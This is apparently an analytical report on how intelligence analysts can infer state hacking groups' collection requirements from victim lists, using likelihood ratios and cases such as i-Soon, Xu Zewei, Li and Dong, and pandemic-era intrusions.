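Stepping stones are common enough to appear in official warnings. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), an advisory on the website of the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), describes how Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence picked out transport companies that had business ties to its primary target, then exploited the trust between the companies to try to get further access. Such a victim is still evidence of a requirement, but the requirement concerns the primary target.

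In industries that criminals also target, money is a serious alternative explanation for an intrusion. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* (2026), Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google, says that ransomware and extortion often hit companies whose products, such as drones, have both civilian and military uses. He also describes state hackers who break into defence manufacturers so that they could disrupt production in a future war. An analyst looking at defence companies should add preparation for sabotage as a sixth explanation, because a state that wants to be able to stop a factory may not be seeking intelligence from it.

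Several explanations can be true of the same break-in. Hackers with a broad assignment may pick the easiest targets within it, and hackers with a narrow assignment may copy everything because sorting files takes time.

### Weighing the explanations with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. An analyst begins with the odds that she would have given a specific requirement before seeing the evidence, and multiplies:

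odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst in Sudland starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that Norland's hackers have a specific requirement on batteries, because they usually collect broadly. She then learns that within one month they attacked the laboratory, the instrument maker and the law firm, and nobody else that she knows of. She guesses that she would see this 60% of the time if the hackers had the requirement and 10% of the time if they didn't. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, or a 60% probability.

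A second security company, using its own data, now finds the same hackers inside a battery trade association. If this report carries equal weight, the odds become 36 to 4, or 90%. If the second company had only republished the first company's findings with fresh commentary, its report might be worth a ratio of 1.2, since the company would at least have had a chance to spot a gross error. The odds would then be 7.2 to 4, or 64%. An analyst who mistook the copy for an independent report would be 90% confident when the evidence justifies only 64%. The many retellings of the APT32 story are copies in this sense.

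The figure of 10% hides four different rivals, and it is worth writing them out separately. These numbers are also invented:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of this evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific requirement | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Broad collection | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Stepping stone | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Money | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Easy target | 20% | 2% | 2% |

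The evidence has nearly ruled out money and easy targets as explanations. Broad collection now makes up three quarters of the remaining doubt, so the analyst should look for evidence that tests it, such as whether the same hackers also broke into Sudland's shipyards and farm ministry. More evidence of the same kind would be worth about 4.5 instead of 6, because broad collection explains it better than money or easy targets do.

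None of this makes the guesses accurate. The same evidence gives a probability of 86% if the starting odds are even and 40% if they are 1 to 9. Writing the numbers down lets somebody who disagrees say which one is wrong.

Plan-matching does badly by this standard. Suppose 95% of victims would fit the national plan if the hackers were working from it, and 70% would fit even if they weren't, because the plan covers most of advanced industry. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the analyst's probability that the hackers are using the plan from 20% to 25%.

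### North Korean emails to Ukraine

Proofpoint's *TA406 Pivots to the Front* describes a few phishing campaigns from February 2025. TA406, a North Korean state group, emailed Ukrainian government bodies under the name of an invented fellow at an invented think tank. The lures were about Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former military chief. When one target didn't click, the hackers wrote again on consecutive days to ask whether the earlier emails had arrived. Some of the same people had earlier received fake Microsoft security alerts, which Proofpoint linked to TA406 with less confidence. The company couldn't recover the final malware or the fake login page, and it reported no theft.

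Proofpoint's account of TA406's motives is an inference. It judged that the group wanted to learn how willing Ukraine was to continue the war. It thought the group was "very likely" helping North Korea's leaders assess the risk to the troops they had sent to Russia in autumn 2024, and the chance that Russia would ask for more soldiers or weapons.

There is a good case that North Korea has a new interest in Ukraine. TA406 had previously spied on government bodies in Russia, and it turned to Ukraine within months of North Korea joining the war. The repeated messages make it unlikely that TA406 chose these targets because they were easy, and a group seeking money would be unlikely to choose Ukrainian ministries. *North Korea's TA406 Targets Ukraine for Intel* (Vijayan, 2025) adds that Proofpoint knew of no other North Korean group targeting the same organisations. This is consistent with a task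 given to one unit, but it also means there is no second group whose behaviour could confirm the task.

There is much less evidence for the more detailed claims. TA406 would have sent the same emails to the same officials if Pyongyang had wanted to know about peace talks or how its weapons were performing, or if it had been collecting for Moscow. The likelihood ratio from the emails is therefore close to 1 for the questions about troops and further Russian requests. Those questions are plausible because of what was already known about North Korea's position. The Record, a security news site, also published this interpretation, but it was reporting Proofpoint's findings, so its article isn't independent evidence.

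### Chinese hackers and Taiwan's chip industry

Proofpoint had more evidence for its Taiwan report. In March 2025, UNK_SparkyCarp sent fake login warnings to a Taiwanese chip company. In April and May, UNK_DropPitch posed as an investment firm and wrote to the analysts. In May and June, UNK_FistBump posed as a graduate looking for work and emailed recruitment staff at companies that make, package and test chips. The recipients' jobs matter little here, because recruiters open CVs from strangers. Proofpoint had previously seen only sporadic attacks on the sector in its own data. Tech Wire Asia (2025) quotes a Proofpoint researcher as saying that the company had never seen anyone target some of the victims before.

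From this, Proofpoint inferred that the campaigns probably reflected China's drive to make its own chips, which American and Taiwanese export controls had made more urgent. Some Chinese hackers almost certainly had orders concerning chips, because three groups pursued the subject and one of them targeted analysts, who have little else in common with a chip factory. The choice of analysts also suggests what that group was asked to find out, since analysts know about orders, capacity and prices but little about etching silicon. Stolen research is also valuable to traders, but Proofpoint considered espionage the most likely motive in every case.

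It is less certain that the orders were new. Proofpoint wrote that Chinese groups had targeted the industry for many years and that China had emphasized chips in successive five-year plans. A long-standing priority can't explain why the emails increased in March 2025. Tighter export controls could explain the increase, but Proofpoint didn't connect any of the campaigns to a particular control.

Some details suggest older or broader work. UNK_SparkyCarp had targeted the same company in November 2024, and a fourth group had written to legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation in October 2024. UNK_DropPitch attacked American academics and think tanks in June 2025, so chips weren't its only interest.

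The groups may not all be new either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry* repeats a description of three of them as previously undocumented, but the prefix "UNK_" only means that Proofpoint hasn't watched a cluster long enough to give it a permanent number. UNK_FistBump used malware that Proofpoint had previously seen only from an established group, TA415. TA415 had also attacked Taiwan's chip sector from hijacked university accounts, as UNK_FistBump did. Proofpoint treated them as separate groups because the servers and some of the code differed, and because Chinese groups often share tools. If they are the same group, part of the apparent surge is an established group continuing its earlier work.

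Proofpoint also mentions that many established Chinese groups have moved from phishing to attacking network devices, while new groups have taken up phishing. This could have produced the same record, because a company that watches email would see more Chinese groups even if China's interest in chips had stayed the same. The report is therefore strong evidence of a requirement on Taiwanese chips but only moderate evidence that anyone raised its priority that spring.

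### Russian hackers and drone makers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* (February 2026) covers attacks on the companies that supply armed forces. It describes attempts by Russian state hackers and politically motivated volunteers to compromise defence contractors as well as military systems, "with a focus on organizations involved with unmanned aircraft systems". It includes both attacks on companies and attacks on soldiers in which the attackers only imitated the companies' products.

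Only the attacks on companies are direct evidence of an interest in drone makers, and the press coverage makes them easy to confuse with cases where hackers impersonated companies. El Periódico's *Google alerta del aumento de ciberataques de Rusia y China* (2026) reports that a Russian espionage cluster called UNC5976 had since January 2025 used hundreds of web domains that posed as defence contractors from Britain, Germany, France, Sweden, Norway and elsewhere. Those contractors should be counted as lures. The newspaper adds that the main aim was to steal drones' routes and algorithms, but the fake domains aren't evidence of that. Much of the Russian activity that The Hacker News (2026) lists from Google's findings likewise involved drone-themed lures or people who fly drones. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* reports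 that Google also found Iranian hackers posing as drone makers to reach other defence staff.

Hacking the soldiers who fly drones would also answer different questions from hacking the engineers who design them. A Russian commander might want to know where a Ukrainian drone unit is operating tonight, while a Russian manufacturer might want to know how the aircraft resists jamming. El Español's *La industria de defensa, bajo asedio digital* (2026), another account of Google's report, describes the attacks as supporting military operations on the ground as well as stealing sensitive information. El Periódico reports that the pro-Russian hacking collective KillNet claimed in late 2025 to have helped identify sites connected with drone production. Such groups have reason to exaggerate, but a list of factories would be more useful for choosing what to bomb than for copying a design.

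Google later described a broader set of targets for UNC5976. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (August 2026), summarised in Security Affairs' *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, reports that the cluster's targets included military, aerospace and defence organisations as well as NGOs, mostly in Ukraine and Armenia. An interest in drone technology doesn't explain why the cluster targeted NGOs. UNC5976 may have had several requirements at once, or a general assignment covering countries that matter to Moscow.

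Better evidence about the manufacturers came from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found a Russia-linked group using its Claude model to spy on Ukrainian government agencies, military drone manufacturers and organisations in Europe. Anthropic considered the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain link to Russian intelligence. Anthropic's analysts may well have read Google's report, but they had their own data on how the hackers were using Claude, so this is much closer to an independent report than to a copy.

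Together, the two companies' findings make it very likely that Russia had an intelligence requirement covering Ukrainian drone makers. This was already likely because Russia was fighting a war in which both sides relied on drones, so the findings added less than they would have for a country at peace. The reports are less useful for determining whether Russia mainly wanted to copy the drones, jam them or find the factories.

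## Who chose the target: orders, contractors and anticipation

In the Norland example, the analyst considered why the hackers targeted a battery laboratory, but not who chose the target. An intelligence officer may have ordered them to break into it, or a contractor may have read about the laboratory in a business newspaper and thought that somebody in the government would pay for its data. In the second case, Norland may have no intelligence requirement on batteries.

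In ordered targeting, a client names a subject or a victim and the hackers attack it. In anticipatory targeting, the hackers choose the victim because they expect a client to want what it holds. Both can produce the same list of victims, so telling them apart requires records from the hackers or their clients. Three American prosecutions of Chinese hackers and two leaks of secret documents provide such records. An indictment gives only the prosecutors' side, so the claims below about the defendants are allegations.

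### The officer who named the mailboxes

Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan on 3 July 2025. *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker* made the charges public five days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), Xu was a general manager at the technology company Shanghai Powerock Network and "worked on taskings from the SSSB". The SSSB is the Shanghai State Security Bureau, an arm of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles foreign intelligence outside the military.

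Reuters (2025) reported that Xu told an Italian court he was a victim of mistaken identity and that somebody may have hacked and used his account. His family says he is only a technician. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, drawing on court papers, reported in *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026) that a jury trial in Houston was listed for 6 July.

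The most useful allegation appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors say that on 19 February 2020 Xu confirmed to an SSSB officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. On 22 February, they say, the officer told him to get into specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists there who were working on COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had the contents.

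The earliest dated instruction in this account therefore came after the break-in. An earlier order may have sent Xu to universities doing coronavirus research, with the officer supplying names once he was inside. Or Powerock may have broken into the university for some other reason, and the officer then noticed its coronavirus research. The first explanation is somewhat more likely, mainly because prosecutors allege that SSSB officers were already supervising the hacking. The choice of university is weak evidence either way, since most large research universities employ virologists.

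Either way, somebody at the SSSB wanted these researchers' mail by 22 February at the latest, and the requirement could have been weeks old by then. An outsider who knew only that hackers had entered a Texas university could not have inferred that requirement, but one who had logs of which mailboxes they opened would have come close.

Xu's defence that somebody else used his account would clear him if true, but the messages could still be a real exchange between a hacker and an intelligence officer. They would lose their value as evidence only if prosecutors had misidentified the officer or misread the messages.

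Press coverage has made the dates unclear. Government Technology's *DOJ Says Chinese Hackers Stole COVID Research from Houston Universities*, which reprints a Houston Chronicle story, places break-ins at two or more Houston-area universities early in the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Justice dates Xu's report of the second university's compromise to 30 January 2021, by which time the group had changed how it worked. An analyst who relied on the newspaper would count two universities in the first rush for pandemic research instead of one. The story also mentions a victim in North Carolina and notes that nobody knows whether China used the stolen research.

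### Search terms in a law firm's mail

Prosecutors allege that from late 2020 Xu and others exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email product, as part of a campaign that Microsoft named HAFNIUM. An FBI official said in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement that the campaign had targeted over 60,000 American organisations and compromised more than 12,700. The main thing those organisations had in common was their email software, so an analyst can infer almost nothing from the victim list about what China wanted to know.

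According to the U.S. Department of Justice, hackers who broke into a law firm with offices around the world, including in Washington, searched its mail for information about particular American policymakers and government agencies. Their search terms included "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong". Judging only by the firm's practice areas, an analyst might have inferred that the hackers were interested in trade disputes or patents.

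"MSS" is the name of the hackers' client. A service that searches an American law firm's mail for its own name and for "Chinese sources" may be trying to learn what Americans know about it, and perhaps who has been talking to them. That would fit the MSS, which is responsible for counterintelligence as well as spying abroad. The terms could also be part of a general search for anything about China policy. Three terms are too few to show which explanation is right, but they are more informative than the other 12,700 victims combined.

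The officers' role in this campaign resembles their alleged role in the Texas university intrusion. On 28 February 2021, Xu updated one SSSB officer on his successful intrusions, and the officer told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. Somebody at the SSSB was apparently keeping a list of networks that had already been breached. In a campaign like that, the evidence of an intelligence requirement is which networks the hackers returned to and what they read there.

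The name HAFNIUM also obscures who the clients were. SentinelLABS's *China's Covert Capabilities* examined the companies named in the US indictments and found that they had ties to several Chinese government bodies. Dakota Cary, who advises SentinelLABS on China, told The Hacker News (2025) that analysts usually link intrusions to a named actor, and argued for identifying the companies behind the attacks and the state bodies that hire them. If one label covers several companies with several clients, their combined victims may not reflect any single client's requirements.

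### Twenty-five victims of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi

The second prosecution has a longer list of victims and much less evidence of orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) accuses Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, former classmates from Chengdu, of hacking from 2009 to 2020, partly for their own profit and partly for the MSS. Dong mostly researched victims and Li mostly broke in. Prosecutors say they compromised hundreds of organisations and describe 25, which can be grouped as follows:

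| Kind of victim | Number | Activity listed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, electronics, materials and energy companies | 7 | January 2015 to March 2020 |
| Software companies other than game makers | 5 | March 2017 to February 2019 |
| Defence companies | 4 | December 2014 to March 2020 |
| Game makers | 3 | March 2017 to March 2018 |
| Drug companies | 2 | February to March 2019 |
| Medical device makers | 2 | February 2019 to January 2020 |
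| US nuclear site (Hanford) | 1 | March 2015 |
| British artificial intelligence and cancer research firm | 1 | April 2020 |

An analyst who compared this list with a Chinese industrial plan would find plenty of matches among the engineering, medical and defence companies, but the three game makers fit less well. Li and Dong allegedly took source code, or at least programming files, from all three, including the code of an unreleased game, and it is hard to think of an intelligence requirement for that. They also allegedly took the personal details of millions of students and teachers from an American education company.

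Some of the targets were chosen for money. Prosecutors say Li stole source code from a Massachusetts software company and nine months later, in December 2017, emailed the company under the subject line "Source Code To Be Leaked!" to demand $15,000 in cryptocurrency.

The targeting of the defence companies is more likely to reflect what the state wanted. Prosecutors say Li and Dong stole information of interest to the MSS on subjects including military satellites, high-powered microwave and laser systems, and ship-to-helicopter integration. But the prosecutors don't say which victims' data the pair sold and which they gave to the MSS. For most rows of the table, nobody outside the case can tell whether the client was an intelligence officer, a rival company or a criminal.

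Elsewhere in the indictment, prosecutors say that Li and Dong stole the two drug companies' information from a scientific research and testing firm that worked for both. The two rows may therefore result from a single decision to attack that firm. They overstate how often the pair chose a drug maker, and they are weaker evidence than they appear that the pair had turned to pharmaceuticals a year before the pandemic.

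They had reached medical research earlier than that. In October 2018 Li allegedly got into a US government biomedical research agency in Maryland through a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a program for running websites. In November he tried to exploit the same flaw at Hanford, a nuclear site, and failed. The agency and the site do different work, so the shared flaw probably explains the choice of targets better than any shared subject does.

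Li and Dong also chose victims from public sources. They used business news sites, consulting firms' websites and search engines, and in December 2014 Li looked through a US Navy contracting portal that held information about companies, including a Virginia contractor he later stole from. Hackers might work this way if they were guessing what would sell, or if an officer had asked for naval technology and let them choose the companies.

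### What "perceived desires" refers to

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in some instances Li and Dong "reacted quickly to the PRC government's perceived desires". This is among the clearest official descriptions of anticipatory targeting. For example, prosecutors say the pair targeted a Christian pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church, and scouted a webmail service and a messaging app that protesters in Hong Kong were using.

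Neither example concerns the pandemic, and prosecutors don't explain why Li looked at vaccine companies, so the phrase may not apply to the indictment's pandemic charges.

Even the attack on the pastor could have been ordered. Li and Dong were in touch with an MSS officer in Guangdong, who allegedly gave Li a previously unknown browser exploit when Li had trouble breaking into a Burmese human rights group's mail server. An officer who helped with one target could have asked for another in a phone call. Prosecutors may have seen enough of the pair's communications to rule that out, but the indictment doesn't give the evidence for the word "perceived". An outside analyst could have reached the same conclusion just by comparing the dates of the ban and the attack.

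### Four looks at pandemic research

None of the 25 numbered victims is there because of pandemic research. The pandemic allegations come in a separate list of dated acts:

| Date in 2020 | Alleged act | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 27 January | Li searched for vulnerabilities | Maryland biotech firm that had announced work on a possible vaccine less than a week earlier |
| 27 January | Li conducted reconnaissance | Massachusetts biotech firm publicly known for work on a possible vaccine |
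| 1 February | Li searched for vulnerabilities | California biotech firm that had announced work on antiviral drugs the day before |
| 12 May | Li searched for vulnerabilities | California diagnostics company publicly known for work on test kits |

Each of these belongs in the lowest grade, "scanned", because the indictment doesn't allege that Li broke into any of the four companies or stole anything from them. These scans are better evidence of interest than most, because two of them closely followed an announcement by the company scanned. Li was very probably looking for pandemic research.

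It is unclear whether anyone had asked him to look. The pair allegedly read business news to find victims, and that news would include a company's announcement of vaccine work. By late January 2020, a hacker in China would hardly have needed an officer to tell him that vaccine data might be valuable to the MSS or a Chinese drug company.

Li also kept up his other work. On 28 January, the day after he looked at the Massachusetts vaccine firm, he was inside an Australian solar energy company's network. In March he got back into the webmail of a company that designs gas turbines, and browsed 40 archives of files on a Spanish defence firm's server. On 13 June he allegedly looked at a defence contractor, a cancer biotech firm, a spaceflight company and three means of communication used by people in Hong Kong. Li seems to have added the pandemic to a long list of subjects, which doesn't look much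 like retasking.

The British firm is harder to interpret. It worked on artificial intelligence and on cancer, and Li was in its network in April 2020, when many medical companies were turning to the coronavirus. An analyst could count it as an AI, medical or pandemic target, but Li may have chosen it only because it ran vulnerable software. The web address of his hidden access there contains the word "confluence", the name of a document-sharing program for companies, as does the one he used at an Australian defence contractor. Prosecutors say that the pair usually got in through publicly known flaws in popular products, including collaboration software, and that some of the flaws were so new that many users would not yet have installed the fixes. They list no theft from the British firm, so there are no stolen files to show what he wanted.

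### What i-Soon's customers ordered and what it offered them

In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that hacked for the country's government, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included staff chats, contracts and product manuals, and gave outsiders a rare view of such a company. Later that year, American prosecutors charged two Chinese police officers and eight people who had worked for i-Soon. For many victims, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* states whether the customer or the company initiated the hacking.

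i-Soon allegedly worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and these bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. Sometimes a bureau asked for a hack. At other times i-Soon hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the results.

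| Target | Date | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|
| Executive of a Hong Kong newspaper | February 2017 | Police ordered the hack; i-Soon gave data to the MSS in May as well |
| Dissident in the United States | 2017 to 2019 | Police ordered the hacks |
| Texas group promoting religious freedom in China | July 2018 and June 2020 | Police ordered both; prosecutors mention no order for an attempt in December 2019 |
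| Taiwan's foreign ministry | June 2018 | An associate of i-Soon got in; i-Soon sold the access to the MSS |
| India's foreign ministry | April 2022 | An associate got in; i-Soon sold or tried to sell the access to the police |
| New York State Assembly | July 2022 | i-Soon got in, then tried to sell emails to several MSS offices |
| US religious organisation | Before 2022, and 2022 to 2023 | i-Soon got in and offered access; at least one agency then gave it directions |
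| US state research university | February to April 2020 | Not stated |

The indictment describes attacks on 16 organisations or people, counting the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency as one. In four cases, prosecutors say that police officers ordered an attack. In six, i-Soon or an associate had the access first and then offered it for sale. They don't say who chose the other six, although police helped to hack one of them, an American newspaper. (One paragraph adds an order to attack a US-funded news service in December 2016, but two others give the target of what seems to be the same attack as a New York newspaper.)

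All four ordered targets were Chinese dissidents, news organisations or campaigners, and all four orders came from the police. At least three of the four foreign ministries, which look most like traditional espionage targets, were speculative targets. Prosecutors don't say who chose the fourth, Indonesia's. This pattern could easily be an effect of the available evidence. Prosecutors charged two police officers and no MSS officers, so they may know more about what the police asked for than about what the MSS wanted. Prosecutors also chose which 16 cases to describe, so the cases aren't a random sample of i-Soon's work.

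The sales pitches give a better idea of what customers wanted than the victims do. The MSS was particularly interested in the Taiwanese inboxes because they held correspondence with the US State Department. The police were interested in the Indian inbox for the same reason, and Chen Cheng, i-Soon's chief operating officer, advertised it as containing information on an American military capability. Part of what the buyers wanted was therefore information about the United States, which the victims' locations in Taiwan and India would not reveal. To interest MSS officers in the New York emails, i-Soon's staff showed them a message from members of a religious group banned in China, evidently thinking it would sell better than anything about the government of New York.

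With the religious organisation, i-Soon reversed the usual sequence by breaking in first and then offering the access for sale. At least one agency responded with interest and directions. i-Soon's offer had prompted at least some of that interest, so an analyst who learned only of the directions would wrongly conclude that the agency had wanted the organisation hacked. Prosecutors say the Chinese government was interested in the organisation because the group had tried to operate in China and openly criticised the government, so i-Soon had correctly guessed what its customers would want.

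Customers also found new uses for data that i-Soon already held. Months after i-Soon breached the New York newspaper's website, a police officer asked the company to identify addresses in China from which people had visited the site, to help locate dissidents. Because of that delay, outsiders could not have inferred the request from the date of the breach.

In August 2017, two i-Soon executives identified a list of organisations that had criticised the Chinese Communist Party, and the company later attacked one of them, the US-funded news service. Prosecutors don't say that a customer had asked for the list. If nobody had, i-Soon was choosing targets from the same public record that an outside analyst would use to predict them.

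The university is the easiest case to overinterpret. Between February and April 2020, i-Soon allegedly got into 21 user accounts, took data from several systems and compromised a web server for the university's health sciences centre. In the same months, the SSSB officer allegedly named the Texas researchers' mailboxes. But prosecutors don't mention the pandemic or a customer in the university case, and they don't say what the data was. The health sciences centre makes an interest in the virus plausible, but even if i-Soon had that interest, it may have been following an order or hoping for a sale.

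### When the list came first

The Soviet Union had a more orderly system. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that collected scientific and technical secrets, passed thousands of documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. They showed which Western technologies Soviet officials wanted and how they tried to get them. In 1985, the CIA described the system publicly in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

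Soviet ministries that built weapons requested Western equipment and documents, sometimes specifying a particular model. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms industry, combined the requests into an approved list, provided money and divided the work among the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The ministries then judged the value of what they received.

An analyst could learn much more from a theft under this system than from one by i-Soon. If a Soviet agent stole the manual for a particular radar, there was a good chance that an official in Moscow had put that manual, or something close to it, on a list. But the thefts showed only part of the list, because the collectors filled only a minority of the requests each year. Western investigators who knew only what had been stolen would have learned what Soviet agents could reach, and could easily have missed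 the items the ministries wanted most.

The Soviet collectors were mainly intelligence officers and their agents, and their system is not direct evidence of how China tasks its hackers. Xu's alleged exchange with the SSSB officer most resembles the Soviet system, since the officer named particular mailboxes. But the officer named them after Xu had gained access, whereas the Soviet list existed before the agent set out.

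### What survives when hackers guess

Suppose that a Sudland laboratory announces a breakthrough in solid-state batteries and hackers from Norland attack it a week later. An analyst considers three explanations and gives each an invented probability:

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of such an attack | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland ordered it | 20% | 60% | 45% |
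| A contractor expected Norland to pay | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Neither | 50% | 5% | 9% |

The analyst can now be about 90% confident that somebody either wanted battery data for Norland or expected Norland to buy it, but she should be only 45% confident that there was an order to target the laboratory. The difference matters a great deal if she wants to know what Norland's government has decided, but hardly at all if she wants to know whether the laboratory needs better defences.

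A contractor's guess about what its client wants is still evidence of the client's interests. i-Soon was paid per inbox, so it would have had trouble paying its staff if it kept guessing wrong. It was also selective in approaching people, and its first rule for phishing, repeated three times, was not to send messages in batches. When a contractor with years of sales picks a target this carefully, its choice probably reflects what clients have bought before, which makes it better evidence of a standing interest than of a new one.

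The argument is much weaker for contractors who break in wherever they can and look for buyers afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice says Chinese contractors do this on a large scale, and that the stolen information is often of no interest to the Chinese government and goes to other buyers. When a break-in took almost no effort, the choice of victim hardly reflects a guess about demand, so the analyst has to look at which victims the hackers spent time on.

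Return visits can help for the same reason, since a contractor who goes back for more of the same material may have found a buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Li and Dong often returned to old victims, in some cases years later. But they also had old passwords and hidden access to try, and at least one return looks like little more than a check on whether that access still worked. On 11 May 2020 Li went back to the web address where he had left a way into a medical device maker's network and found it gone.

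Evidence of what the client wanted to know is strongest when it comes from inside the victim's network. Targeting a few immunologists' mailboxes out of a whole university, or searching a law firm's mail for "MSS", identifies the subject of interest far more precisely than the victim's name does. It still doesn't prove that the client ordered the choice, because a contractor can look up immunologists on a university's website. Only the officer's alleged message of 22 February links those mailboxes to a client.

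Agreement between contractors is weaker evidence than it seems. If three companies attack battery laboratories in the same month, they may have received the same order, or they may all have read the same announcement. Their choices are independent only if they had different reasons for making them. The three contractors could also be working for three local offices that had never consulted each other, since 43 bureaus were buying from i-Soon alone. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence of a national priority.

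Contractors who guess what the state wants weaken inferences about timing the most. They don't have to wait for a ministry to write a requirement or an officer to pass it on, so they can attack before the state has decided anything. Li allegedly searched for a way into the California antiviral company one day after its announcement. If he was acting on his own, the one-day gap shows how quickly he reacted to the news, not how quickly the state retasked him.

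## How fast states turned to pandemic research in early 2020

Li's one-day gap is a response lag, the time from a trigger to the first known hostile act on the new subject. The trigger is the dated event that supposedly created the new requirement. The disclosure lag is the time from the first known act to its first public report.

Suppose Sudland's laboratory announces its battery breakthrough on 1 March. Norland's industry ministry asks for details on 10 March, the hacking unit gets its orders on 20 March, and on 25 March the unit breaks into the instrument maker undetected. On 20 April the law firm catches the same hackers in its mail server, and on 1 September a security company publishes the story. An outsider would calculate a response lag of 50 days and a disclosure lag of 134 days. In fact, Norland responded in 24 days, and its hackers took five days to act on their orders.

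### Choosing the trigger

At least three kinds of events could have prompted states to start targeting pandemic research. Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let vaccine developers elsewhere start work. Individual companies then announced vaccine and drug projects.

On 1 February Li looked for weaknesses in the network of the California company working on antiviral drugs. That was 32 days after Wuhan's announcement, 21 days after the genome was published and one day after the company's announcement. Which interval to use depends on what is being measured. The 32-day interval helps show how quickly China's hackers reacted to the outbreak, while the one-day interval helps show how closely Li was following the business news.

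An analyst who picks the trigger event after seeing the attacks can make any state look quick, because something relevant nearly always happened in the preceding week. It is safer to choose the trigger first and use it for every actor. Wuhan's announcement is a suitable trigger for attempts to learn about the outbreak itself, such as how many people were ill. For attempts to steal vaccine secrets, the genome's publication is probably better, since there was hardly any vaccine research to steal before then.

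### Why the first known act is only an upper limit

If an attack was a response to the trigger, the state had responded by the date of that attack. It may have first responded much earlier, in attacks that nobody noticed or reported, so the measured lag is an upper bound on the true lag.

The gap between the bound and the true value depends on visibility, the share of real attacks that observers detect and report. Suppose Norland's hackers attack a new battery organisation every three days, and outsiders detect one attack in ten. On average, outsiders will miss nine attacks before they detect one, so the first known attack will come 27 days after the real start. There is a 35% chance that they miss all of the first ten attacks. If outsiders detected half of the attacks, the average delay would be three days.

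Two states that start targeting pandemic research on the same day can seem to have started weeks apart because security companies have more customers where one of them operates. A careful hacking group will also look slower than a clumsy one.

### When the victim was already a target

The upper bound holds only if the attack was a response to the trigger. A group that already spies on drug companies may attack one soon afterward by chance. If it contacts such companies at random about once a month, then even without a new order the chance of a contact is 18% within six days of the trigger, 57% within 25 days and 81% within 50 days.

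This is a problem for pandemic research because hackers had long targeted medical secrets. Willkie (2020), a law firm's briefing on pandemic hacking, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups had reportedly targeted pharmaceutical, biotechnology and cancer research since at least 2013. Officials told The Washington Times (2020) that Li and Dong's targets over more than ten years had included pharmaceutical companies.

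The measurement can still be useful if the analyst knows that the group attacked such victims more often after the trigger than before, or if the victims share something that only the new subject explains. Li's case meets the second condition, since all four companies he looked at were publicly known for pandemic work. APT32's email of 6 January meets neither. The group had long spied on Chinese officials, and if it wrote to one official body a week on average, there was a 58% chance of an email within six days of Wuhan's announcement even if the outbreak had not changed its targeting.

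### The dates for six actors

The table uses the same two triggers throughout. The last column is about whether the dated act was a response to the pandemic, not whether the attribution is correct.

| Actor | First dated act in 2020 | Days from Wuhan's announcement | Days from the genome | Disclosure lag | Evidence that it was a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT32 (Vietnam) | 6 January: tracking email to a Chinese ministry | 6 | 5 days before it | 107 days | Weak |
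| Li and Dong (China) | 25 January: search for weaknesses at a vaccine firm | 25 | 14 | 178 days | Strong for the pair's own interest, weak for an order |
| Xu (China) | 19 February: confirmed access to a Texas university | 50 | 39 | Over five years | Strong from 22 February, if the allegations are true |
| APT29 (Russia) | None published; the first advisory came on 16 July | At most 198 | At most 187 | Unknown | Strong, but undated |
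| Charming Kitten (Iran) | April: fake login page sent to a drug company executive | 92 to 121 | 81 to 110 | Weeks | Moderate |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 25 September: breach of a vaccine developer | 269 | 258 | 89 days | Fairly strong |

Even the figures in the well-documented rows vary slightly by source. Those for Li and Dong start from the search of the Maryland firm on 25 January. The South African broadcaster SABC News starts its account with the Massachusetts firm on 27 January, and counting from that date gives a response lag of 27 days and a disclosure lag of 176. Xu's date is the day he allegedly told his officer about the break-in, so the break-in must have happened earlier.

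Disclosure lags depend heavily on who discloses the case. Security companies published the APT32 and Lazarus cases within about three or four months. Prosecutors keep cases secret while they still hope to make an arrest. US prosecutors had charged Xu by 2023, according to Columbia Gorge News, but the public learned of it only after his arrest in July 2025. So at least 18 months of the lag in his case came after the US government knew enough to indict him.

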